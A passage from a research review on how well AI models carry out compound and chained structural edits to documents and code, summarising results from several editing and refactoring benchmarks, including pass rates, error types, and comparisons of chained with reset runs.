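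Longer requests failed more often. Opus 5 passed 89% of requests with two edits, 92% with three, 82% with four, 69% with five or six and 67% with seven or more, though the last two groups contain only 13 and 6 cases. But edits it had managed alone still succeeded 91% to 97% of the time in combined requests of every length. If each edit succeeded independently 95% of the time, 90% of requests with two edits and 60% of those with ten would pass, which is close to the observed decline. Longer requests therefore seem to fail for Opus 5 mostly because they contain more edits that could fail, rather than because each edit gets harder. Harada and colleagues found the opposite for style instructions with models from 2024.

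### What the failed documents look like

Opus 5 failed 83 of the 642 cases. In 24 it produced no document, and in the other 59 it produced a valid document with something wrong in it. Park and colleagues sorted the 59 by type:

| Type of error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong setting, such as the wrong style of footnote number | 23 |
| Wrong internal structure | 20 |
| Missing element | 7 |
| Change made in the wrong place | 4 |
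| Wrong content | 4 |
| Change nobody asked for | 1 |

In most of these cases, the model attempted the edit and got a detail wrong. Omissions are fairly rare, and most are missing brackets or empty matrices in equations. A user would probably notice those sooner than a cross-reference that points to the wrong section.

These counts provide little evidence about combined requests, because 68 of the 83 failures were in single-edit cases. The count of unrequested changes may also be low partly because the checks cover only selected properties of the rest of the document.

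### Kinds of operation and how many a task needs

Laban and colleagues studied which operations make a task difficult. In one part of their DELEGATE-52 benchmark, GPT 5.2 made 14,973 single *round trips*, each an edit followed by an instruction to undo it. The score measures how closely the final document matches the original. The researchers tagged each task with the operations it requires, from a list of 11 that includes sorting, classification, and splitting and merging. Tasks need two operations on average, and only 5% need four or more.

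Tasks that involve splitting and merging (*r* = −0.080), classification (−0.076) or knowledge of a file format (−0.060) tended to score lower. Tasks that involve manipulating strings of text (+0.068) or referencing (+0.043) tended to score higher. Laban and colleagues suggest that splitting and classifying are harder because the model has to consider the whole document and can lose or misplace information as it does so. Mean scores also fell steadily as the number of operations increased, from 94.0% for tasks with one operation to 82.6% for tasks with five.

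All these correlations are very weak. The correlation of −0.080 for splitting and merging corresponds to 0.64% of the variation in scores. If a quarter of the tasks involved splitting, they would have scored less than a fifth of a standard deviation below the rest. The rank correlation for the number of operations is −0.043, which corresponds to about 0.2% of the variation in ranks. This weak correlation is compatible with the 11-point gap between tasks with one operation and tasks with five because so few tasks need five.

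The correlations also don't establish cause, because the researchers didn't assign operations to documents at random and some kinds of document are harder than others. GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3% on science and engineering files and 89.9% on everyday documents, so splitting would look harmful if it came up more often in the everyday ones. Laban and colleagues call the results preliminary because they come from one model. Their significance tests may also be too favourable. The finished benchmark has at most 3,100 tasks, so most of the round trips probably repeat a task.

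Counting operations is also different from counting edits, because sorting is one operation even if it moves every line in the file, and five operations may all contribute to a single change. The score could underestimate how hard compound tasks are, because a model that skips part of the first edit has less to undo in the second.

Wang and colleagues found a much larger difference between kinds of edit. They tested their own editing method with Claude 4.5 and GPT versions from 4.1 to 5.2. Consistency scores averaged 85% after changes to the wording of a paragraph, but 54% after edits that moved or renumbered sections. Requests with three to five dependent edits scored 86%. A user who asks to move section 4.2 in front of section 4.1 is requesting one change, but it can affect many places in the document. The number of places each change affects may therefore indicate difficulty better than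 the number of changes requested.

### Restructuring code

Refactoring is a structural edit to code that reorganises it without changing what it does. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) collects 1,099 examples from 18 Java projects. They include extracting part of a method (a named block of code) into a new one, moving a method to another class, and merging a method back into the code that uses it. These roughly correspond to splitting, moving and merging sections in a document. In 177 examples, the developer combined two such changes. To pass, the new code must compile, satisfy the project's tests and contain the requested restructuring.

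In a sample of 200 examples, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.1-Codex passed 138 of 167 single changes (82.6%) and 13 of 33 combined changes (39.4%). Xu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to edits that were incomplete or differed from the request.

Here the combined rate is well below the 68% given by the product rule. The mix of changes can't explain the whole gap. Nearly all the single changes were extractions or moves, and multiplying the agent's success rates on those two types gives at least 61%, however its 29 failures were divided between them. But the combined examples may have involved harder code, and there were only 33 of them.

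Older models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o-mini passed 59% of extractions and 22% of moves. The product of those rates is 13%, but it passed 23% of the requests for both. DeepSeek-V3 passed 68% of extractions and 19% of moves, also a product of 13%, and passed 21% of the requests for both. For these models, making both changes was about as hard as making the move alone.

Reviewing the model's code affected success more than the number of changes requested. When Xu and colleagues added a second GPT-4o-mini agent to review the code and return it with comments, success on extract-and-move requests rose from 33 to 115 of 142. Success on moves alone rose only from 92 to 109 of 410. A model that scores low on combined requests in a single attempt without review may therefore do much better when its code is reviewed.

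### Requests with many requirements

Chart editing has some of the longest requests. In *ChartRevise*, Tang, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) had five small models edit programs that draw charts and checked each requirement separately. After further training, Qwen3.5-9B met about 90% of the individual requirements in two benchmarks, ChartEdit and the editing part of Chart2Code. But it met every requirement in 85% of ChartEdit requests and only 28% of Chart2Code requests, which include most of the longest ones.

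The product rule predicts this pattern. If a model meets each requirement 90% of the time, it should complete a request with 12 requirements 28% of the time. In ChartEdit, 62% of edits were fully correct, with nothing missing or extra and a program that still ran, compared with 9% in Chart2Code.

The researchers also broke down the results of Phi-3.5-Vision, an older small model, by the number of requirements. Almost none of its edits were fully correct on the longest requests. At least 85% of those requests came from Chart2Code, so the effect of length is hard to separate from other features of that benchmark. Further training helped the model meet more requirements at every length, but on requests with 15 or more requirements, it also made more unrequested changes than before training.

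When a request is long, missing changes are easy to overlook. While building their training data, Tang and colleagues used a model to judge whether each edit had succeeded. In 34.6% of the compound edits it judged, the model accepted a result that lacked at least one requested change. The researchers then had a second model check the requirements one by one.

They also scored changes that a request implies but doesn't mention, such as removing a legend entry along with the data it describes. Qwen3.5-9B made 73% of these implied changes in ChartEdit and 77% in Chart2Code, compared with about 90% of the changes the user stated. The cross-reference change in Request 1 is also implied.

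## Experiments that separate finding the places from writing the changes

If a model leaves a wrong section number in a reference after a section is split, it may have overlooked the reference, or it may have found it and written the wrong number. Both count as the same failure in a pass rate. Researchers can distinguish them by giving the model the correct edit locations and measuring how much its results improve.

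Tao and colleagues separated the two tasks in diffusion language models that edit code. These models fill gaps over several rounds, using the text on both sides. The gaps must be in place before filling starts, so the researchers could either let a model choose their locations or put them in the correct places themselves.

The tasks came from CanItEdit, a test set introduced in *Can It Edit?* (2023). Each of its 105 Python problems has a detailed and a brief instruction, making 210 tasks. A model solves a task if its edited program passes hidden tests. Tao and colleagues compared each original program with its reference solution and found 68 tasks with one region to change and 142 with several. All the models were versions of DiffuCoder, an open 7-billion-parameter model, that had been trained further on about 20,600 examples of edits.

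| Method | One region (68 tasks) | Several regions (142 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-and-replace | 48.5% | 11.3% |
| Model predicts the regions, then fills them | 27.9% | 5.6% |
| Full rewrite | 27.9% | 3.5% |
| Researchers supply the correct regions, model fills them | 30.9% | 25.4% |

On tasks with several regions to change, the model that was given the correct regions solved more than twice as many as search-and-replace. It did worse than search-and-replace on tasks with one region, so it wasn't better at writing code in general. It did poorly on single-region tasks with long gaps, solving only 1 of the 32 that needed more than 32 new tokens, compared with 20 of the 36 that needed 32 or fewer.

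Besides where to edit, the supplied regions show how many changes to make and exactly which lines each one replaces. Even so, the model solved only 25.4% of the tasks with several regions, so finding the places was only part of the difficulty. The model also relied on the code it was replacing, since a version given only the gaps and the surrounding code solved 14.1% of these tasks.

### How often the model missed a region

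In the 142 tasks with several regions, the search-and-replace model quoted text from every required region in only 31 (21.8%). On average it reached 43% of the regions in a task, and in 45 tasks it proposed a single edit. The model that predicts the regions and then fills them also proposed too few edits, averaging 1.55 per task across all 210 tasks, compared with 2.78 in the reference solutions. Giving it the correct number of edits raised the average only to 1.80, and the share of tasks solved fell from 12.9% to 11.9%.

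Success also depended closely on coverage in the published counts. Search-and-replace solved 10 of the 31 tasks in which it reached every region (32%) and 6 of the other 111 (5%). Some of this difference arises because the 31 tasks were easier. With the correct regions supplied, the infilling model solved 42% of them and 21% of the others. But supplying the regions raised success more in the tasks where search-and-replace had missed at least one region (from 5% to 21%) than in those where it had reached them all (from 32% to 42%).

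### Damaging the correct regions on purpose

Tao and colleagues then introduced errors into the correct regions and ran the same infilling model again. These are its results on the 142 tasks:

| Regions given to the model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| All correct | 25.4% |
| One required region left out | 6.3% |
| Every region widened by a line on each side | 7.7% |
| Every region narrowed by a line | 11.3% |
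| Every region moved down by a line | 4.9% |
| One needless region added | 20.4% |
| Two needless regions added | 8.5% |

Leaving out a region makes the change there impossible, because the software keeps everything outside the gaps unchanged. The rate doesn't fall to zero, presumably because the hidden tests don't check every difference between the original and the reference solution.

Widening the regions may do so much harm because the model has to write out some correct lines again, as in a full rewrite, and can get them wrong. The reason is less obvious here because the model can still make every required change and can read the old lines.

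The extra copying may not explain the whole drop. Widening each region by four lines gave 7.0%, hardly worse than widening by one. On tasks with a single region, the model solved 21 of 68 whether or not the region was widened by one line. The model had trained only on regions that fitted the changes exactly, so it may have handled wider ones badly because they were unfamiliar. Tao and colleagues note that other infilling methods might be less sensitive to boundary errors.

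Another experiment started from incorrect regions and repaired them. The researchers kept the passages that the search-and-replace model had quoted, discarded its replacements and had the infilling model write new ones. The infilling model solved 15 of the 142 tasks (10.6%) this way. Adding the missing regions alone raised that to 19, and correcting the boundaries of the existing regions alone raised it to 20. With both repairs, the model solved 31 (21.8%), close to the 36 it solved with entirely correct regions.

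The gain from each repair alone is small enough that it could be due to chance. The evidence for a gain from both repairs together is stronger, with a 95% interval of 5 to 18 percentage points. This combined gain also exceeds the sum of the two separate gains, which makes sense if many tasks had both kinds of error, because a model that finds a missing region but marks it badly still fails.

### Making one replacement at a time

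A model that tends to leave changes out might do better if it made one replacement, read the updated program and then decided what to do next. Tao and colleagues tried this in two ways without retraining the search-and-replace model.

In one version, the software applied the first valid replacement the model proposed, discarded the rest and asked again, up to five times. The model still solved 11.3% of the tasks with several regions, the same as when it proposed all the replacements at once. On tasks with one region, success fell from 48.5% to 36.8%, which suggests that the extra rounds gave the model more chances to spoil a finished edit. In about a third of the tasks with several regions, the first replacement either broke the program's syntax or made the program differ more from the reference solution.

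The other version required the model to propose exactly one edit per round. The model solved only 4.9% of the tasks with several regions. Just over half of all runs ended because it proposed more than one edit, as it had learned to do in training, so the result is weak evidence against working in small steps. In both versions the model also had to decide what remained to be done, whereas a user who asks for one change per turn makes that decision.

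### How far this applies to ordinary chat models

Most people use autoregressive models, which write from left to right and are much better at these tasks than DiffuCoder. Tao and colleagues include three for reference, all doing full rewrites and given only the 105 detailed instructions. GPT-4o solved 79.4% of the tasks with one region and 69.0% of those with several. Qwen3-8B, about the same size as DiffuCoder, solved 67.6% and 43.7%.

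The product rule from the theory section, applied to each model's success rate on one region and the number of regions in each task, gives an upper limit of about 51% for GPT-4o and 32% for Qwen3-8B on tasks with several regions. Both did clearly better. The diffusion model with search-and-replace achieved 11.3%, close to its limit of 13.5%. The severe drop therefore seems specific to these small diffusion models, although the study's short test on prose found the same gap between supplied and predicted locations. The study didn't measure how many regions the autoregressive models missed.

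Research on bug repair gives a closer comparison. *Beyond Localization* (2026) gave three repair systems built on language models the correct locations and tested them on 300 real GitHub issues. The number of issues solved rose from 84 to 121 for one system, from 88 to 129 for another and from 98 to 117 for the third. Even with the locations, no system solved more than 43% of the issues, and systems failed on some issues they had solved without that help. *Loc2Repair* (2026) likewise found that Gemma 4, GLM-4.7 and Qwen 3.5 left many issues unresolved even when given the correct list of files.

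Renaming something throughout a program resembles a structural edit more closely than fixing a reported bug does. In a structural edit, the user says what should change, and the other changes follow from that. In a rename, the new text is easy to write, and most of the work is finding every place that needs it. A bug report describes a symptom, so the system has to work out both what is wrong and where.

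### Renaming and missed call sites

A call site is a place where a program uses a particular function. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to list every call site of five functions in a small Python library, and it found about 67% of them. It did no better with a language server, a program that analyses code and reports where each name is used. Xu therefore attributes the missed call sites to a lack of thoroughness in the agent, rather than to poor search results.

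With ordinary text search, the agent changed every site in every run when it had to rename six functions, each used in two to six files. When it had only the language server, which returned locations without the text found there, it missed a site in a third of runs. Showing the text as well reduced that to a sixth. One site it missed in both cases was a comment, which the server doesn't count as a use of the function. The study is small, with two or three runs per task, and the model may have seen the library in training.

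Renaming may be easier than listing because an agent can search for the old name, and any remaining match shows that the job isn't finished. This check doesn't work for renumbering. After Request 1, the transcript has a new section 3, so a search for "section 3" can't distinguish an outdated reference from a correct one. Simple renames may therefore make agents look more reliable than they would be at renumbering.

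Agents do much worse when they must also work out which other names should change. In *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring*, Bellur, Ullah and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a developer renames one thing and then has to rename others to match. In one example from the Apache Flink project, changing "JoinHint" to "QueryHint" led the developer to rename 24 items, which affected 39 files. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 renamed 6 of the 24 items and changed 4 of the 39 files. On ten more cases from the same project, with access to renaming tools, it made 27% of the required renames on average.

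The researchers also built a test of 157 such cases, all from after May 2025, with 1,573 renames in total. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, found 73% of the required renames, but only 28% of the renames it made matched the developer's. Several models that saw only the file containing the original rename found 10–22% of the required renames. Searching the whole project therefore caught more of the required renames but also changed more names that should have stayed the same. In one extreme case, the agent OpenCode, running o4-mini, replaced "doc" with "document" throughout a project and made more than 3,700 unnecessary renames. This is like changing every "section 3" in a report to "section 4", including in a citation of section 3 of another report.

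Some of these errors are debatable. In the Flink example, the developer kept the old names of the public methods, but nothing in the original rename indicated that the agent should do the same. The scores measure agreement with one developer's choices, and a user could have stated those choices in the request.

### Larger restructurings

For *SWE-Bench ProMax*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 170 real refactorings in seven programming languages. The developers' versions changed 11.5 source files on average. GPT-5.2 did best of six models, with 41.2% of its results passing every test.

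To see why agents failed, Shi and colleagues counted the files that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 changed. The counts closely matched the developers' for small refactorings but were lower for larger ones. Nine in ten of the developers' changes involved about 20 files or fewer, while nine in ten of the agents' involved about 10 or fewer. The researchers report that the agents often edited the central files correctly but didn't carry the change through to outlying call sites, documentation, configuration and test files.

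File counts are indirect evidence, however, because an agent can sometimes solve a problem with fewer changes than the developer made. Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show how often this happens in bug repair. They gave four coding agents 404 bugs that the original developers had fixed with edits in several places:

| Agent and model | Changed every file the developer changed | Fixed the bug |
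|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 66% | 93% |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 49% | 43% |
| Qwen Code (Qwen3-Coder-Flash) | 40% | 27% |

Claude Code fixed at least 108 bugs without touching every file in the developer's solution. The two weaker agents sometimes changed all of those files and still failed to fix the bug. Most bugs can be fixed in more than one way, but failing to update a section number after a section is split is nearly always an error.

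Upgrading a software library poses a similar problem to renumbering, because the new version can make old code wrong in places that nobody mentioned. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 203 such upgrades. The best, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, completed 100. In the 1,262 failed runs across all ten, the agents often updated some affected files and missed others.

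Luo and colleagues then gave the agents written guidance to read the migration documentation, update affected code throughout the project and test the result. With this guidance, Copilot CLI completed 15% more upgrades and Codex completed 6% more, both using GPT-5.5. Some of the omissions may therefore have been avoidable, but the experiment can't show which of the three instructions helped.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measures completeness separately from correctness. Each of its 20 tasks requires an agent to move an entire project to a different language, framework, platform or build system without changing what the program does. One check determines whether the old technology is gone, and another runs thousands of tests on the program's behaviour. Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, made 520 attempts in total.

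In 180 attempts the migration was incomplete or missing, and 30 of these preserved the program's behaviour by skipping the work. In another 252, the agent completed the migration but broke something. Only 88 passed both checks, and 28 of those also passed a final check in which six other agents looked for differences. Writing the changes correctly was therefore a bigger obstacle than completing them all, though translating a program into another language is far harder than correcting a section number. Many of the completed migrations were nearly right: 58% passed at least 99% of the behaviour tests, and 26% passed all of them.

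## Experiments that chain edits and compare them with fresh starts

If a model handles the first request of an editing session well and the fifth badly, errors it left in the document earlier may be the cause. The fifth request may also be harder than the first, or the conversation may have grown long enough to make the model less accurate. In a chained run, all three can happen at once.

A reset run serves as the control. The model gets the same requests in the same order, but each turn starts from a correct document. Scores fall in both runs if later requests are harder, but only in the chained run if the model's earlier errors cause the decline. The comparison works best when only the document differs. If the reset run also opens a new conversation for every request, the gap between the runs will include any harm from the long conversation in the chained run.

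*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests coding agents by having them repeatedly extend a program, always starting from their own earlier code. Replacing that code with a reference solution between turns would remove the causal link between early decisions and later problems. A reset run does this to show how much of the decline depends on that link.

### Success at one turn and success on all turns so far

A model succeeds at a given turn if it carries out that turn's request and leaves the rest of the document unchanged. A stricter standard requires every turn so far to have succeeded. The share of runs that meet this standard can never rise from one turn to the next, and it usually falls even in reset runs. At the 87% success rate per turn used earlier, turn 5 still succeeds 87% of the time, but only about half of the runs have had five correct turns.

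Many tests use neither measure and instead compare the working document with the correct version, which counts an old error again at every turn until something removes it. Suppose a model drops the split in Request 1 of the transcript, and the user then asks for a change to the sentence about the chair. Even if the model makes that change perfectly, the document still has no hiring section because the old error persists. A dropped split can also cause a new error, such as moving the topic tag to the wrong section. Both persisting and new errors lower the score of a chained run, but only a new error means that the model handled a later request badly.

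The *PPTC-R benchmark* (2024), an early test of slide editing, reported accuracy by turn and by session. Every model had a session accuracy below 4% when editing existing templates with instructions in several languages.

A document can also end up correct after a faulty run. *ProductWebBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models build or change websites while a simulated user revealed the requirements in stages. After each later edit, software repeated the checks that the site had already passed. Of 8,737 runs, 259 ended with a site that passed all 19 final checks, but in 61 of those the model had failed to complete a stage or had broken something earlier. In 674 runs, the model had completed the requested change to an existing site by the end, whatever the state of the rest of the site. In 11% of these, it had at some point broken something that worked earlier in the run.

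### A web page damaged and repaired in five steps

*MT-Web2Code* is an editing test that includes a reset run. The researchers took 102 finished web pages from 16 fields and used software to damage each one in five steps. A coding agent receives the most damaged version and must undo the steps in reverse order, one per turn. The software saves the page before each step, so every turn has a known correct result.

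The test has two tracks. In the region track (53 pages), each step removes a whole part of the page, such as a navigation bar or a section. The agent sees a picture of the missing part and a red box where it belongs, and has to write the code that restores it. In the local track (49 pages), each step adds three small defects. A defect can be a missing or duplicated element, or a change to an element's wording, font, colour, alignment or spacing. Red boxes mark the defects, but the agent gets no picture of the correct result and has to infer it from the rest of the page. In both tracks, the instructions tell the agent to change nothing else.

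The table shows average scores out of 100 for the repaired part and for the rest of the page. The repaired part has four fifths of the weight in the combined score.

| Model | Region track: repaired part | Region track: rest of page | Local track: repaired parts | Local track: rest of page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.4 | 65.7 | 76.4 | 96.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 70.2 | 95.5 |
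| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.3 | 65.7 | 71.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.5 | 63.8 | 79.4 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 53.5 | 73.9 | 98.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.8 | 56.0 | 79.5 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.2 | 53.8 | 77.9 | 99.1 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 55.5 | 51.2 | 76.1 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 50.9 | 77.9 | 99.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 48.3 | 35.8 | 48.2 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 38.7 | 31.6 | 70.1 | 98.4 |
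| GLM-4.6V | 36.4 | 34.1 | 33.5 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 8.9 | 14.5 | 22.4 | 88.1 |

Scores in the two tracks aren't comparable, because Kimi K2.6 judged the region track, including its own work, while a program compared images in the local track. The researchers also used Kimi K2.6 to select difficult tasks for the local track, which probably lowered its score there.

In the local track, nearly all the models left the rest of the page almost unchanged and differed mainly in how well they repaired the defects. In the region track, they also did much worse on the rest of the page. The paper attributes the lower scores of some larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to needless layout changes outside the missing region. This could explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, but Opus 4.7 tied for the best score on the rest of the page.

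The six best models in the local track scored 78 to 84 on repairing removed and duplicated elements, higher than they did on alignment or spacing. But the red boxes showed the models where to look, and a user who doesn't know that a tag appears twice can't point it out.

The control run used only Kimi K2.6. The model's scores stayed steady when each turn started from a correct page, which suggests that later turns weren't harder. Its scores on chained edits fell further below these as editing went on. Together, these results are good evidence that earlier errors lowered later scores.

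It is less clear how often old errors caused new ones. Under the scoring weights, damage that only remains in the rest of the page can lower the score by at most 20 points. But in the local track, an old error could also lower the score of a correct repair below it by pushing the repaired part down the page, so that it no longer lines up with the correct image.

### Stronger controls from coding

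Experiments on code have compared chained and reset runs with more models. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 98 tasks from the histories of seven software projects. In the reset runs, agents started each task from the project's real code at that point, and frontier models scored over 80%. In the chained runs, agents built on their own code from earlier tasks, and the highest score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The score combines how much of the new functionality works with how well the agent avoids breaking existing functions. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% in the reset runs to 21% in the chained runs.

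The agents kept completing new features throughout the chained runs, but damage to existing features accumulated. Deng and colleagues traced the failing tests in Opus 4.6's runs and found that inherited failures, along with tests that could no longer run, made up a growing share in later stages. About 57% of the traced failures began with faulty code in the right place, rather than an omission or an unnecessary change.

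Long sessions may also explain part of the gap. In the chained runs, the software had to shorten the agents' history repeatedly, whereas each reset run started fresh.

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing only the starting point. They collected code that agents had declared finished but that still failed hidden tests. Five frontier models then attempted the same tasks from either the original code or the flawed code, with no record of the earlier agent's work. On 90 programming tasks, GPT-6 Sol's success rate fell from 65.6% to 33.5% when it started from the flawed code, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 72.2% to 20.0%. The other three models' rates fell by between 21 and 54 percentage points. Yet half of the flawed versions already passed at least 98.4% of the hidden tests.

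The models tended to leave earlier omissions in place. In many cases, the earlier agent had failed to change a file that the reference solution changes. Models that started from the original code changed these files in 41–48% of runs, but those that started from the flawed attempt did so in only 7–15%. They often opened the files without changing them. GPT-6 Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, compared with at most 2 of 30 for each of three other models.

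The models in this experiment still had the request that described the missing work. In an editing session, the user's next request may not mention a dropped split at all, which gives the model even less reason to look for it. However, Li and colleagues deliberately chose flawed starting points, so their results show how much harm an inherited error can do, not how often one arises.

### Chains of text edits

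Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested chains of edits to text in *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs*. Their dataset, InstrEditBench, has more than 30,000 editing tasks on Wikipedia articles, program code, database languages and papers in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting. A language model wrote the instructions, and an automatic check compared the old and new texts to filter out poor edits. The researchers then trained small editing models, called FineEdit, on the data.

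For the chained test, the researchers sampled 100 texts of each type, each with several requests that didn't contradict one another. The model applied each request to its own previous output, and they scored only the final text, using BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words the output shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

As with the overlap scores in *EDITEVAL*, a model can get a high BLEU score mostly by copying. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *HyperEdit*, therefore used the same dataset but compared only the edited passages. The two methods give opposite results for FineEdit-Pro, a model with 3 billion parameters:

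| Type of text | Whole text, single edit | Whole text, chain | Edited passages, single edit | Edited passages, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database languages | 0.952 | 0.812 | 0.036 | 0.051 |
| Wikipedia | 0.852 | 0.698 | 0.362 | 0.445 |
| LaTeX | 0.954 | 0.846 | 0.128 | 0.250 |
| Code | 0.954 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.091 |

All eight models with results for both settings scored higher on edited passages after chains of edits than after single edits. HyperEdit, the paper's new model, rose from 0.157 to 0.248. Chaining is unlikely to have made the models better at editing. Several edits produce more changed text to compare, and BLEU tends to give very short passages low scores because it looks for matching runs of words. The chains also used different requests from the single-edit test.

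The apparent stability of code is doubtful when only the edited passages are scored. FineEdit-Pro's whole-text score barely fell, but its overlap with the correct edits was below 0.1 in both settings, so the high score mostly reflects copying. Shortened inputs may explain some of the low scores on edited passages, since a version of HyperEdit that kept the full text scored 0.187 on single edits instead of 0.157.

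The FineEdit paper attributes the fall in whole-text scores to errors that accumulate and spread from turn to turn. Neither paper includes a reset run, though, and scores can fall even if errors don't spread. If each edit preserved 95% of the overlap with the correct text, four successive edits would preserve about 81%, even if the model handled the last edit as well as the first.

The comparison models are also old, and their results are erratic. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.867 to 0.175 on LaTeX but rose from 0.830 to 0.964 on database languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.130 on LaTeX chains but 0.910 when the prompt included two examples, which suggests that its low score came mostly from producing the wrong kind of output.

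In one of the LaTeX examples, the abstract had two opening markers, and the user asked Gemini to remove the extra one. Gemini removed it but added a second closing marker. An error like this can break the document's structure while hardly changing a word-overlap score.

### Chart edits that get harder over five turns

In *ChartEditBench*, models revise the program behind a chart, following a written instruction or a picture of the intended result. Each turn builds on the model's previous version. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored best overall among the six models tested, but its score fell from 2.46 out of 5 at the first turn to 1.97 at the fifth. The score of InternVL3-1B, a much smaller model, fell from 1.62 to 1.09.

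Scores for following the latest instruction stayed fairly stable, while the charts looked less and less like the correct ones. GPT-5-mini's visual similarity score fell from 1.87 to 1.19, and Qwen3-VL-30B's fell from 2.55 to 1.65. The instruction score covers only the current request, whereas the correct chart includes every change requested so far. The results therefore suggest that the models kept carrying out new requests about as well as before, while their old mistakes stayed in the chart.

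But the requests also get harder by design, from colours and titles at the first turn to new chart types and multiple panels at the last two. Haiku averaged 2.45 on easy edits and 2.00 on hard ones, almost the same as its scores at the first and fifth turns. Since most of the easy edits come from the first turn, these results can't separate the effects of difficulty and inherited errors.

The stable instruction scores are also hard to interpret because later requests more often call for judgement, such as making a chart look more professional. A language model, rather than a set of fixed checks, scores those requests. GPT-5-mini and Haiku did better on them, which could hide a decline on other requests.

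If a new program fails to run, the test starts the next turn from the last version that worked. This stops one crash from ruining the remaining turns, but the chart then lacks the change that failed, much as a document lacks a split that the model dropped.

### How far the four editing tests agree

Only *MT-Web2Code* can attribute a decline to the model's earlier output, and only for Kimi K2.6. The declines in FineEdit's whole-text scores and in *ChartEditBench* are consistent with errors persisting, but they have other plausible explanations. HyperEdit's rising scores don't rule out persisting errors, because they cover only the edited passages and can miss damage elsewhere in the text.

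Together, the four tests make it likely that errors often stay in a document after the turn that caused them. They are much weaker evidence that old errors make a model handle new requests worse. The coding experiments make this second effect more plausible, particularly for omissions, but none of the four editing tests compared chained and reset runs on prose. A direct test could give a model Request 2 twice, once with its own version of the transcript and once with the correct one, and check each time whether the topic tag ends up above the sentence about the lease.

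## Long simulations in which every edit is later undone

Long chains of edits take a lot of work to score because someone has to supply the correct document for every turn. Laban and colleagues avoid this in their DELEGATE-52 benchmark by chaining round trips, each consisting of an edit and its reversal. A perfect model would restore the original document after each round trip, so the original can serve as the correct answer for a chain of any length.

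The benchmark's 52 kinds of document include recipes, subtitles, sheet music, crystallography files and Python programs. The researchers built 310 *work environments*, about six for each kind. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a set of edits with their inverses (usually five to ten pairs), and a few related files that the edits don't require. To come up with the 2,125 pairs of edits, the researchers, with help from Claude models, imagined who might work with each document, such as an auditor or a grant writer for a set of accounts.

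### A ledger split and merged again

In one simulation, a model splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, by type of expense and then merges it back. The model also receives related files, including the organisation's expense policy, and writes out the new files in full. After the merge, software compares the result with the original. The merged ledger, including any errors, becomes the starting document for the next pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back.

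The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 edits. The model is never told that an edit will later be reversed. Each edit runs in a fresh session, so an error can reach later edits only through the working document. For example, if the model puts a payment in two files in the first session, in the next it receives two identical entries and has to work out whether the organisation paid twice.

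Some structural edits destroy the information needed to undo them. For example, once a model reorders a report's sections, nothing in the report shows the original order. In such cases, the instruction also requires the model to record that order in a separate file, which the second session can use. Any error in that file carries over to the restored document.

The *reconstruction score* after *k* edits is

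RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *d*)

where *s* is the original document, *d* is the document after *k* edits (*k*/2 round trips), and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1, usually given as a percentage. The researchers wrote a separate similarity function for each kind of document. For a recipe, the software extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg or listing the ingredients in a different order doesn't. If a quarter of the ingredients disappeared, the score would fall by about 10 points.

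Because of these weights, a score of 70% doesn't necessarily mean that 30% of the words are wrong. The score also measures only how well the document is preserved, so a model that ignored both the edit and the instruction to undo it would score 100%. However, Laban and colleagues found that models rarely skipped an edit altogether.

### Scores after 20 edits

The table shows the average scores of all 19 models after one round trip and after ten. The last column shows what the score after ten would be if every round trip preserved the same share of the remaining score as the first did.

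| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Constant-loss prediction for 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7% | 66.1% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 66.0% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8% | 60.5% | 38% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 59.3% | 42% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 49.5% | 31% |
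| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |
| o3 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 20% |
| o1 | 86.4% | 48.1% | 23% |
| GPT 5 Chat | 83.3% | 46.8% | 16% |
| GPT 5 Mini | 86.3% | 45.1% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 35.8% | 6% |
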